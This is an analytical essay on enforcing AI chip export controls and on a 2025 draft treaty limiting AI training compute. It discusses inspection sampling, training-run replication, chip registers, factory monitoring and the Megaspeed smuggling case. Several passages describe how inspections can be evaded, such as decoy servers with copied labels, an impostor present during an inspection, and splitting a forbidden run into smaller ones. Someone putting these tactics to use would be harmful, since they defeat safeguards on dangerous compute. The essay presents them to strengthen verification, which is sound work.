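Two proposals for enforcing US controls on exports of advanced chips to China suggest that such a program would be affordable. *How to Enforce The Chip Ban* (Schneider, Fist and Heim, 2023) estimated that 5,000 inspections a year, costing under $5 million, would give more than 90 percent confidence that nobody was smuggling chips by the thousand. By the formula, 5,000 checks have a 90 percent chance of revealing a loss if about one chip in 2,200 is missing. That is roughly 2,300 chips in a stock of 5 million, so the estimate looks reasonable.

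Aarne and Grunewald, in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, count site visits rather than checks of individual chips. They calculate that 70 visits a month for every million chips, with more visits to larger sites, would have a 95 percent chance of detecting the diversion of any given chip within six months. They estimate the cost at $2.5 million a year, about 0.005 percent of the chips' purchase price. That leaves about $3,000 per visit, which seems low for trained staff who may have to travel abroad. Even at ten times that cost, the visits would come to only about 0.05 percent of the purchase price.

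The formula works only if inspectors draw the serial numbers from the whole register before deciding where to travel. Checking 300 chips in one building gives no information about the chips in the building next door. The sample also cannot include unregistered chips.

### Why notice spoils the result

If 1,000 of 100,000 chips are missing, a random list of 300 will include only about three of them. An owner who sees the list in advance needs to bring back only those three. If the owner could do this for nine out of ten missing chips on the list, the chance of detection would fall from 95 percent to about 26 percent, the same as if only 100 chips were missing.

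The INF Treaty's nine hours' notice left little time to move a ballistic missile unseen, but an AI chip fits in a shoebox and would be easier to move secretly. Inspectors could announce a visit to a site without saying which chips they wanted to see, so the owner would need to have all of them ready. They could also arrive unannounced.

With enough notice, the owner can also prepare fakes. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the alleged scheme used non-working copies of servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for machines that had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the credentials of everyone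 present, confirm that the machines run and examine the labels for tampering. Having a running chip prove its identity with its built-in secret cryptographic key is a stronger test, because copied labels would not be enough to pass it.

Avellar and Grunewald also propose a check with deliberate advance notice, in which the inspecting agency would name a chip and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send it to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. An owner would struggle to meet the deadline if the chips were on another continent, but might manage it if they were in southern China, since a flight from there to Singapore takes about four hours. Owners would therefore have to use an established courier, which makes it harder to hide where the parcel came from. The check seems better suited to catching smugglers than to catching a government with its own aircraft.

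### Repeating part of a training run

Inspectors calculate the hash of the weights saved in the training record and compare it with the hash on the chip. A match shows that the chip held those weights. To check how the developer produced them, inspectors start from an earlier saved copy, repeat the recorded training up to the next copy and compare the result with that copy. They can then check the record for anything the treaty limits, such as the total computation or the type of data.

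Inspectors can repeat just a sample of the training run. Suppose a record divides the run into 1,000 stretches and inspectors repeat 30 of them at random, using 3 percent of the original computation. They have a 96 percent chance of picking at least one false stretch if the developer invented 100, but only a 3 percent chance if the developer invented one. A single false stretch could be enough to join real weights to an invented history. The weights would probably jump at that point, so inspectors should choose the stretches where the weights change most. They can also test whether each saved copy does unusually well on the data it supposedly just saw, since models tend to memorize recent examples.

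Two runs of the same training rarely match to the last digit, because chips round numbers and may add them in a different order. Inspectors therefore have to allow small differences, which a cheater could try to hide something within. Scher and Thiergart warn that it may be impossible to show that only a given record could have produced the weights.

A developer could also split one forbidden training run into ten separately recorded runs, each below the limit and starting from the weights the previous one produced. Shavit proposes requiring every run to start from random weights that inspectors can reproduce, so a run that started from partly trained weights would fail the test.

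Repeating a run also doesn't show what a chip did the rest of the time. Inspectors would like to add up all the recorded work, compare it with what the chips could have done and show that too little capacity was left over for a violation. But chips often redo calculations to save memory. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, a developer reports a run as 10²⁵ FLOP although the chips performed 1.5 times as many. A dishonest operator could exaggerate this extra computation and use the difference for unreported work.

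Even a flawless check would cover only how a developer trained a model. It would not show whether the model was dangerous, and Curtis and Wyckoff note that the design would not stop anyone from copying a model or using one that already existed. The check would also require the developer's code, data and weights, which a government might guard as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons. Scher and Thiergart propose repeating the training runs in a data center that both sides trust not to leak, and estimated that creating one would take one to six years. Later designs would do this work inside sealed equipment.

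### Counting chips with people and cameras

Scher and Thiergart also describe what rival governments could do without waiting for new chips. Each government would report where its AI data centers were and how many chips they held, and keep these figures current in a register. Inspectors would visit to count the chips and check that a random sample of the listed ones were there. If governments feared that chips could be moved out and back between visits, inspectors would install cameras facing the chips, and both sides would monitor everything that passed through the gates, much as American inspectors did at Votkinsk.

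The main weakness of random visits is that each one shows only where the chips were on that day. The cameras and gates address this by keeping the last count valid until the next visit, as the IAEA's seals do.

Inspectors could also check a site's electricity use, though this works less well where older and newer chips, or AI chips and ordinary computers, share a building. Governments could make monitoring easier by moving chips into fewer data centers. Companies could still own the chips and use them remotely.

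Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting what the chips could do by restricting the connections between them. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange adjustments to the weights. A group of about 128 well-connected chips can run a finished model and needs to send only text in and out. If every group had a fast internal network but a very slow connection to the outside, the groups could answer users' questions but could not easily train a large model together. Inspectors could check the cables and monitor them with cameras, without having to read code. The limits might also block permitted uses such as generating video, and they would fail if developers found ways to train with much less communication.

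Methods for splitting a training run across sites have already made small data centers harder to ignore. Scher and Thiergart say that several data centers with perhaps 5,000 chips each might be able to carry out one large run together, so inspectors may have to cover many more buildings. They also expect a government that wanted to cheat to spend billions of dollars on it, and ordinary serial numbers would not stop such a government.

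The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Scher and Thiergart did this work, says that such inspections could begin almost immediately. MIRI's *Summary* acknowledges that they would need a tighter and more detailed agreement, because foreign inspectors would have to enter the buildings. Governments would find this big concession even harder to make if the chips were on military bases, so Scher and Thiergart advise against putting chips there.

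### What exists today

The table shows how long Scher and Thiergart thought each part of Shavit's design would take. They made these estimates in November 2024, with low confidence, assuming political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001.

| Part | State in late 2026 | Estimated time to build |
|---|---|---|
| Secure chip identity | Advanced AI chips hold a secret key, but a state might be able to extract it | 1–3 years |
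| Register of owners and locations | No international register | Under 1 year |
| Fingerprints of weights on the chip | Proposal | 1–5 years |
| Training records for inspectors | Developers save copies of weights for their own use, but have no shared format for inspectors | Under 1 year |
| Repeating parts of a run | Research, with no data center that rival states both trust | 1–6 years |

The register is the simplest part to build, but it does not exist yet. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls, holds export filings and license applications that list quantities and buyers. These show how many chips a buyer has received over time but not how many it still has. Only one group of pre-approved foreign data centers has to keep inventory logs and report to the agency twice a year, according to Avellar and Grunewald.

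Starting a register in the United States would involve few companies. Convergence Analysis' *Report Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy*, written before the 2024 election, put the combined market share of Nvidia and AMD at more than 95 percent. Tracking the chips abroad would be harder. American law already requires US companies to report transfers of some military goods, but Convergence Analysis found no precedent for requiring two foreign organizations to report a sale between them. The US government could threaten to cut off those that refused, but Convergence Analysis expects that allies would object.

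Inspectors are also in short supply. BIS has one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, according to Aarne and Grunewald. BIS carries out about 1,500 checks a year on exports of every kind. It would need four times as many to have a 95 percent chance of noticing 10,000 chips missing from the world's stock.

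## The 2025 draft treaty on superintelligence: declaring, moving and watching chips

A register is useful only if governments have agreed which chips belong in it and what owners may do with them. Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues at MIRI (2025) set out such rules in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which contains a full draft treaty of 15 articles. The treaty would stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people know how to do so safely. The four researchers think learning how could take decades, and that building it sooner could lead to human extinction. They present the text as an example and its numbers as best guesses.

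The United States and China would run the system through an Executive Council, which other powers could join later. The council would decide by consensus. Under it, a Coalition Technical Body would keep the chip register, coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits.

### Limits on training and on chips

Article IV would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers could carry out runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP under monitoring, and smaller runs freely. Everyone could keep using existing models and train them further with up to 10²³ FLOP. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, so the ban would rule out work that was already common. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

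Before a monitored run, the developer would have to show the technical body its code and data and estimate the total FLOP. Inspectors from the United States and China would have to be on site and approve the run in writing. They would check that the code used only methods on an approved list. The technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

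The hardware rules apply to any group of AI chips that has more speed or memory than 16 H100s and shares a site or a fast network connection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. Three standard servers in the same building, with eight H100s each, would be over the limit.

Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly because of how long a forbidden run would take. They calculate that 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. This assumes the chips use low-precision arithmetic at half their top speed, which is optimistic. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, reaching 10²⁴ FLOP would take about five years.

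An owner could try to get around the limit by splitting the work between buildings. Ten groups of 16 chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 73 days if they worked together without losing any speed. The draft forbids this, but inspectors would not visit groups that small. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* concedes that even clusters of 16 H100s probably cannot be monitored reliably.

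### Why other proposals allow a thousand times more

Koopmanschap and Barten compared the limits in eight proposals. Four give no numbers. Two of the others, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre, ban training only above 10²⁷ FLOP.

| Proposal | Bans training above (FLOP) | Monitors or licenses training above (FLOP) | Monitors or licenses hardware above (H100-equivalents) |
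|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 10²² | 16 |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 10²⁵ | None given | None given |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | About 100 |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | About 1,000 |

Nobody knows how much computation it takes to train a dangerous model, so the proposed limits mostly reflect how much risk each proposal would allow. A limit of 10²⁷ FLOP is about a hundred times the training computation that Wasil and colleagues gave for the most powerful systems of 2024. It would have left existing methods of development mostly alone and stopped only much larger runs. MIRI wants a wide margin, so it sets its limit below the computation used to train the leading models of 2025, even though it did not consider those models dangerous in the relevant sense.

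MIRI also allowed for the agreement taking effect one or two years after publication. It used an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. By that estimate, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP after two years would produce a model as capable as one that needed 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the start.

A higher compute limit is much easier to verify, but it permits far more capable models. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, 100 H100s could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about four months, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that a cluster of this size fits in a 12-meter container. Finishing a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in the same time would take 100,000 H100s, which draw about 100 megawatts. MIRI acknowledges that higher limits are more practical to monitor but says that it gave this little weight.

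### Finding chips and moving them

Article V gives each state 120 days to find every covered cluster on its territory, bring it into a declared facility and send the technical body a register. The register must list the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. States would update it at least every 90 days.

Governments would start by requiring owners to report their chips, and would check these reports against several years of sales records from chipmakers, server makers and distributors. They could also interview the technicians who build data centers. To encourage owners to come forward, governments could buy their chips or offer cheap electricity at monitored sites.

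A data center with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could usually stay where it was, with cameras and other monitoring equipment added. Clusters with fewer than 1,000 would have to move into shared facilities, where their owners could still use them remotely. The draft suggests that inspectors be able to reach each facility within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights.

An appendix sets out a timetable that starts with the largest clusters, because most AI chips are in relatively few buildings.

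| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to train with 10²⁴ FLOP | Monitoring in place by |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

Under these deadlines, a cluster of exactly 1,000 H100s would come under monitoring just before it could finish a forbidden training run. Larger clusters with the same deadline could finish sooner. A cluster of 9,000 could finish in about 31 hours but might not be monitored until day 10.

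The appendix's timetable also conflicts with the treaty text. Article V requires states to bring in all covered clusters within 120 days, but the appendix expects those with 16 to 100 H100-equivalents to take up to two years. Unless negotiators fixed this, honest governments could breach the treaty after four months because they had not yet found every university cluster.

Some plans would skip the search and track only new chips, which will soon outnumber the old ones. Scher and colleagues reply that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world's total. They estimate that smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, adds that smuggled chips often leave no formal records, and that governments may exclude chips in military data centers.

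### Why factories are easier to watch

Article VI covers the production of new chips. The technical body would coordinate monitoring of memory and processor factories, and of testing, packaging and assembly. A factory would have to stop making AI chips if inspectors could not track its output. Barnett, who also helped write the draft, considers monitoring production much easier than finding chips already sold.

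An AI chip contains one or more logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, and several stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI explains that in the packaging method TSMC uses for leading AI chips, the dies and stacks sit side by side on a thin piece of silicon that connects them. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, reports that TSMC does about 90 percent of this advanced packaging and that Taiwan has 92 percent of leading-edge logic production. ASML makes all the extreme-ultraviolet machines, and the largest of the three memory makers has about 57 percent of their market.

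Packaging plants and memory factories are probably better places for inspectors than the factories that make logic dies. Epoch AI found that the four largest AI chip designers used more than 90 percent of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory by value in 2025, but only about 12 percent of advanced logic dies. An inspector in a logic factory would therefore have to sort AI chips from a much larger flow of processors for phones and other products, whereas almost everything in the packaging plant would be relevant.

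The later steps are more spread out. Nvidia's annual report lists TSMC and Samsung as makers of its dies, and Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet as contractors, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). Some US plants have begun producing AI chips with government subsidies. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), the assembly of boards and server racks is much harder to trace because it involves many components and takes place in Asia, the United States and countries such as Mexico. Inspectors should record each chip's identity before it leaves the packaging plant.

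China's chipmaking ability is harder to judge. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites one assessment that Chinese chipmaking is "generations behind" in areas such as extreme-ultraviolet machines, and another that Chinese chips are approaching parity with recent Western designs. Both could be right, since a country may be able to make good chips but not many of them. MIRI says China is trying to reproduce every step of the supply chain and is making slow progress.

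China would be a founding member under the draft and would have to open these factories to inspectors, but American analysts could not easily check whether it had listed all of them. Records from TSMC and ASML would reveal nothing about chips China made entirely with its own equipment. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the monitoring methods that take longest to develop may be ready only after production has spread.

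The draft is stricter about chipmaking machines than about chips. Members could normally sell chips to one another, with each sale tracked, but selling the machines would require the agreement of the whole Executive Council. A chip is useful for a few years, but a state that built a chip industry and then left the treaty could keep making chips for much longer. The council could also cap the number of AI chips made each year.

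### One chip, from factory to data center

The draft treaty leaves the details of factory monitoring to an annex, so the records given below for the first steps are the ones that tracking would need. The records for the later steps come from the treaty's articles.

Suppose an American company orders a chip with one logic die and eight memory stacks. TSMC makes the dies in Taiwan, and inspectors record how many from that batch pass testing. SK Hynix makes the memory in South Korea and reports how many stacks it ships. A packaging plant then assembles the parts into finished chips with serial numbers, and inspectors can compare the counts. If 10,000 dies and 80,000 stacks went in, the plant must account for 10,000 chips, including any it scrapped. IAEA inspectors keep track of nuclear material in much the same way.

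A contractor in Mexico then builds the chip into a server and records the serial numbers of the chips inside. The two governments must notify the technical body at least 14 days before the server moves to Texas. The technical body must approve the transfer and may send inspectors to watch it. The governments and the technical body agree on the route, who has custody and who confirms receipt. The technical body can also require a chain-of-custody record, which shows who held the chip at each stage.

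When the server reaches the monitored hall, the operator adds the chip's serial number, position and connections to the register. While the chip is running, the operator declares the work it does, and inspectors compare the declarations with their own measurements. A broken chip still counts as working until the technical body certifies that it has been destroyed. This would prevent owners from diverting good chips by reporting them as failed.

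The transfer rule would need some adjustment for ordinary repairs. If each broken chip left separately, the operator of a site with 100,000 chips would file more than one notice a day at the failure rate given earlier, and wait two weeks each time.

### Checking use and switching chips off

Article VII would let inspectors stay at declared sites continuously. They could use cameras, meters and reruns of declared work. Their main job would be to tell whether the chips were running existing models, which is allowed, or training new ones. Military and intelligence sites could have more automated checks and fewer visits from foreign inspectors.

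Scher and colleagues expect it to take another two to five years to develop chips that can report securely on their own use. Until then, they consider physical access necessary. If the technical body decides that its methods cannot rule out forbidden use, the operator must switch the hardware off, and inspectors must keep confirming that it stays off.

This makes verification much simpler, since it is easier to confirm that a machine has no power than to establish what it is calculating. It also puts the burden of uncertainty on the operator, who then has a reason to help develop better verification methods. But Barnett points out that shutdowns would end the economic benefits of running existing models and make the agreement much more expensive.

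The voting rules create a further problem because every member of the Executive Council can veto the technical body's decisions. Read literally, the rules would allow the United States to keep an American data center running after the technical body had decided that nobody could verify its use, and China could do the same.

Challenge inspections have the same weakness. The council has to approve each one by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection on their own territory. The inspected state must also approve the members of the team. Each country could face up to 20 inspections a year. Article X requires a state to admit inspectors within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials may watch the site and search vehicles that leave it.

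Scher and colleagues rely on other pressures to deal with this. Both governments would keep using their own intelligence services, and the technical body would have to give them everything it learned. If a state had credible evidence that another was trying to build superintelligence, Article XII would allow it to respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, a military strike. The right to inspect therefore depends, between the two leading powers, on what each fears the other would do if refused.

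The draft also assumes that existing models are safe enough to keep running. Scher and colleagues made that judgment in August 2025, and models have become much more capable since. In 2026 the US government temporarily banned Anthropic's model Claude Fable out of concern that people could use it for hacking and terrorism, according to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Barnett notes that a model that takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. If a dangerous model already existed, inspectors would have to monitor clusters far too small for the draft to cover.

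### Intrusion and cost

*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* responds to the common objection that tracking chips would lead to a surveillance state. It focuses on Plan A, a separate 2026 proposal for a deal between the United States and China. The essay compares chip rules to American rules for medicines such as Xanax. Manufacturers and pharmacies must register and accept inspections, but a month's supply still costs about $14 and most people never notice the rules. The essay adds that in January 2026 the Trump administration already required chipmakers to check who their customers were and how well those customers protected their chips.

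The comparison works well for registration and routine inspections but less well for the draft treaty, because an official who inspects a Xanax factory does not represent a rival power. Under Article IV, a Chinese inspector could stop an American company from training a model and would have supervised access to its code and data. To limit the harm, the draft requires logs of access and forbids inspectors to take away data or storage devices. An inspector could still remember a useful idea, which the logs would not show.

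Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse the power to track chips and researchers. They argue that without a treaty, one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence, which would be a greater danger to freedom. This reply is strong for readers who expect superintelligence soon but will not persuade others.

Scher and colleagues also accept that the agreement would hurt companies and financial markets and would delay useful AI. The ban would probably cost far more than the inspections. A company that had spent billions of dollars on chips for training could use them only to run older models, do small training runs or carry out approved work such as medical research. Scher and colleagues consider these losses justified if the chance of extinction is even 10 percent.

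### Falling compute needs

The limits would soon become too generous if researchers kept finding more efficient ways to train models. Barnett gives estimates that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the slow end, to have the same effect after one year, the threshold for the ban would have to drop from 10²⁴ to about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and the limit on unmonitored hardware from 16 H100s to five. At the fast end, they would have to drop to less than 2 × 10²² FLOP and about a quarter of one chip.

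The draft therefore restricts research as well. Article VIII would ban or control work on more efficient training, better AI chips and methods for training across many sites. Governments would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organizations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

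Control of research is one of the weakest parts of the plan, because a new training method can fit in a short file and a small group could develop it on hardware the treaty doesn't restrict. Barnett says that restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves. In an emergency, the technical body could immediately lower the limits for up to 30 days without the council's approval, but inspectors would then have to find much smaller clusters.

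### States that stay outside

A state that refused to sign could keep training models while the members held back. MIRI's main reply is that such a state would run short of chips. Members would normally refuse to sell it AI chips or the equipment to make them, and the chips it already had would wear out or become obsolete. States that joined could use the coalition's computing clusters and get help paying for monitoring, which would otherwise be a heavy expense for small countries. States that stayed out could face import bans on their AI services.

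This depends on a few places joining, and Taiwan is the most difficult to include. It makes most of the world's AI chips, but China does not recognize it as a state. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA, without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They propose a similar arrangement for chips. China might object less to inspectors than to an agreement that appeared to treat Taiwan as an independent member.

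Denying chips to outsiders would also work better against large training runs than small ones. A state with a few thousand old H100s could not compete with today's leading companies, but it could reach 10²⁴ FLOP within days. MIRI proposes responding with sanctions and, if those fail, sabotage or force.

A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, destroy its covered clusters and chipmaking equipment or send them abroad. A government leaving to build more powerful AI would have a strong reason to refuse to give up this hardware. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea's weapons program after the country left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

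## The Megaspeed case: sales records and a site visit

The draft treaty would track chips through notices, approvals and custody records. American officials have had to rely on looser records of the same kind to find out what happened to the chips of Megaspeed, a company that began in Singapore in 2023 and rents out computing power. The United States bars the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China, and investigators suspected Megaspeed of passing them on.

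Export controls are national laws that restrict who may receive a chip but mostly leave open what the owner trains with it. No treaty obliged Malaysia or Indonesia, where Megaspeed sent its hardware, to account for the chips on their territory or to let American inspectors in. Members of the draft treaty, by contrast, would have to list every large cluster, and leaving one out would itself be a breach. A treaty would be harder to check than export controls in one respect, because a government hiding chips controls its own customs records. But treaty inspectors would also start from sales records, customs data and visits.

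### How a chip reaches its user

Forlini (2026) explains in *Jensen Huang says Nvidia blacklisted Megaspeed because it wouldn't open some boxes* that Nvidia usually sells to server makers, which build its chips into complete machines and resell them. Megaspeed's machines came from Aivres Systems, a Californian arm of the Chinese company Inspur, according to Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company alleged to have helped China*. The US government had sanctioned Inspur, but Aivres, as an American company, could lawfully buy Nvidia's products and resell them within the export rules. The machines reportedly went to sites in Malaysia and Indonesia that belonged to Speedmatrix, a Megaspeed subsidiary. Megaspeed's customers included the Chinese company Alibaba, according to Thairath.

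| Stage | In this case | Main record | How the trail can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Nvidia | Sales to server makers | The designer may not know the final user |
| Server maker | Aivres | Orders and export filings | The buyer may be ordering for someone else |
| Buyer | Megaspeed | Customs entries | An import record does not show that anyone installed the chip |
| Data center | Speedmatrix sites | Inventories and leases | Crates can stay in a warehouse or leave again |
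| Remote user | Firms such as Alibaba | Rental contracts | The chip stays put while a foreign customer uses it |

The last stage was legal at the time because American rules let Chinese companies rent chips outside China, so even a perfect record of each chip's location would not have revealed a violation. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) changed this in November 2026. It restricts exports to overseas data centers that supply large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries, and it requires sellers to look into indirect ownership. It also requires a license to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for American-owned companies that file reports.

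Licensing a shipment does not by itself ensure that the chips can be tracked afterward. In November 2026 a rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips turned up in Shanghai, reportedly at a site linked to Megaspeed. Voltgrid News' *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026) reports that Gigabyte, the rack's maker, said it had shipped the rack to Malaysia as a licensed sample in late 2025. Nobody has confirmed how it got from there to China.

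Singapore had the same difficulty in a separate fraud case in early 2025. Its authorities knew that a batch of servers had gone to Malaysia but not whether they had stayed there, and the minister responsible asked Malaysia and the United States for help (Fortune, *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments*, 2025).

### The inquiry

The *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026), issued on 16 November, gives the official chronology. Commerce opened its inquiry in 2024, after its monitoring of chip sales turned up suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. The same month, BIS agents and Singaporean officers carried out an end-use check, a visit to confirm that exported goods are where the buyer said they would be and are being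 used for the declared purpose. They also interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead with a criminal investigation.

Press accounts of that handover differ, though they could both be true. The New York Times reported that Commerce halted its inquiry after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in, according to Stanciuc's *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) attributes the pause to the Justice Department's request.

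Even the date of Nvidia's sales ban is in dispute. The two departments and a company spokesman put it in June 2025, but Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators it was July. Tim Teter, the company's top lawyer, made the decision and said under oath that he was certain it was in October, according to Sharpe Research's *Nvidia's top lawyer* (2026). If Teter is right, the ban began about four months after the officials' visit.

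Megaspeed kept receiving chips after all three dates. Bloomberg found Malaysian trade records showing that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, in November 2025 (report summarized in Stanciuc 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). Nvidia's spokesman said that Commerce had allowed Nvidia to send Megaspeed parts and replacement components since the ban. Ordinary repairs can hardly explain a shipment this large. At the failure rate given earlier, 0.45 percent a year, Megaspeed's whole stock would have needed roughly 600 replacement chips annually. More likely, server makers had already bought the chips and delivered them in finished machines. A ban on Nvidia's own sales might not stop such deliveries.

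### What the visits counted

The joint statement on the June check does not identify the building or give a number of chips. Singaporean officers have no authority in Malaysia or Indonesia, where customs records placed the hardware. In October 2025, The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* reported that two employees were present at Megaspeed's Singapore office. So it is unclear whether the agents saw any of the chips in question.

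In December 2025 Bloomberg compared what Nvidia saw on its own site visits with customs records from Malaysia and Indonesia (MEXC reposted the findings). Bloomberg found that Megaspeed had imported 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between its launch in 2023 and November 2025. More than half belonged to the Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300. Nvidia's teams saw only a few thousand Blackwell chips in the data centers they visited, leaving more than 60,000 that they did not see there. An Nvidia official said the company had also inspected separate warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China.

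That may be true. Companies often store chips until a building has enough power, and it is legal to keep them in a warehouse in Malaysia. But most of the Blackwell chips had arrived more than six months earlier, and at Megaspeed's average import price, 60,000 chips would have cost about $2 billion, a large sum to leave unused. Nvidia did not tell Bloomberg how many chips it found in the warehouses. It had also told Washington that it visited eight data center operators, and two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware.

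A gap of this size would be serious for a treaty, because even if each of the 60,000 chips were only as fast as an H100, together they could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about five days.

Nvidia's sales list was also incomplete. When Nvidia told American officials how many chips Megaspeed had bought through hardware partners, its count was 50,000 too low, Bloomberg found. Inspectors sampling from that list could not have picked any of the omitted chips. The customs records, which Nvidia did not control, revealed the error.

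A third total comes from Reuters, which found that Megaspeed had recorded $13.3 billion in contracts for Nvidia hardware, according to International Business Times' *Reuters* (2026). That is almost three times the customs figure, but the difference is not a measure of missing chips, because companies sign contracts for machines that arrive years later or never, and some hardware may have gone to countries outside the customs data.

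During one check in Malaysia, Megaspeed would not let Nvidia's staff open some of the crates. Teter then blocked further sales but did not tell the US government, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no 'red flags' during customer review* (2026). A supplier can do little more than stop selling, because it has no right to search a customer's property. Treaty inspectors would need the right to open any container at a site, and would have to report a refusal at once.

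### What Megaspeed and Nvidia say

Megaspeed says it cooperated with American inspections and takes export control law seriously. In November 2026 it hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its chips and check its compliance, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026).

A census could resolve much of the uncertainty if the firm matched every chip's serial number with the server makers' records and published the result. The firm would need a complete list of Megaspeed's purchases, and Nvidia's list was incomplete. Like any single visit, a census also would not reveal that a chip had spent 2025 in China and then come back. Because Megaspeed chose the firm, outsiders would probably want to repeat part of the count themselves.

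Nvidia argues that it cannot track its products. Teter told two House committees that the chips have no built-in tracking and compared them to Dell laptops and Toyota trucks, whose makers do not know where they end up. The comparison fairly describes current practice, which the Chip Security Act aims to change, but it is weaker as evidence that chips can't be tracked. The GB300 chips that Megaspeed imported in November 2025 cost about $45,000 each and would be much easier to keep a record of than laptops.

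Nvidia's customer checks were not demanding either. Teter said that Nvidia's 2023 review found no "red flags", although Megaspeed had no revenue, and that he still did not know of any diversion by Megaspeed. Sharpe Research found in the transcript that, by Teter's account, no single person was in charge of export compliance at Nvidia.

Speaking about the market as a whole, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled", and added that Nvidia's chips were inside them. He said that diversion was hard to control because it probably happened at the level of a "customer's customer's customer" (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*). He did not say that Megaspeed had smuggled anything.

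### The blacklist and the charges

On 23 November 2026, 17 months after the site check, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six affiliates on its Entity List. American firms now need a license to sell them anything, and officials usually refuse to grant one (Stanciuc, 2026, *US blacklists Megaspeed*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four departments had wanted the listing for months, but that the decision lay with Commerce.

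According to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), the rule cites a "significant risk" that the companies are or will be involved in diverting chips, but does not state that a diversion occurred. A criminal court would require much stronger proof. A treaty body would need a standard between the two, because a forbidden training run could finish while it waited for proof fit for a court, and governments would accuse it of punishing the innocent if it acted on risk alone.

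Prosecutors have charged three people in connection with Megaspeed. The Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), published on 8 December, announced charges against Shuwei Shao, a Chinese national accused of conspiring with Yih-Shyan Liaw and Ruei-Tsang Chang. Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, and Chang were already defendants in the smuggling case described earlier. Prosecutors allege that Shao paid for servers for Megaspeed and its customers, some with ties to the Chinese military, and arranged their shipment to China. He allegedly placed the orders through his own companies to hide who the servers were for, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

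These remain allegations. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, while one of the three people charged in March pleaded guilty in October. Neither Megaspeed nor Nvidia is a defendant. Singapore's home affairs ministry looked into possibly inaccurate declarations, found too little evidence of an offense, and gave Megaspeed's former chief executive a stern warning.

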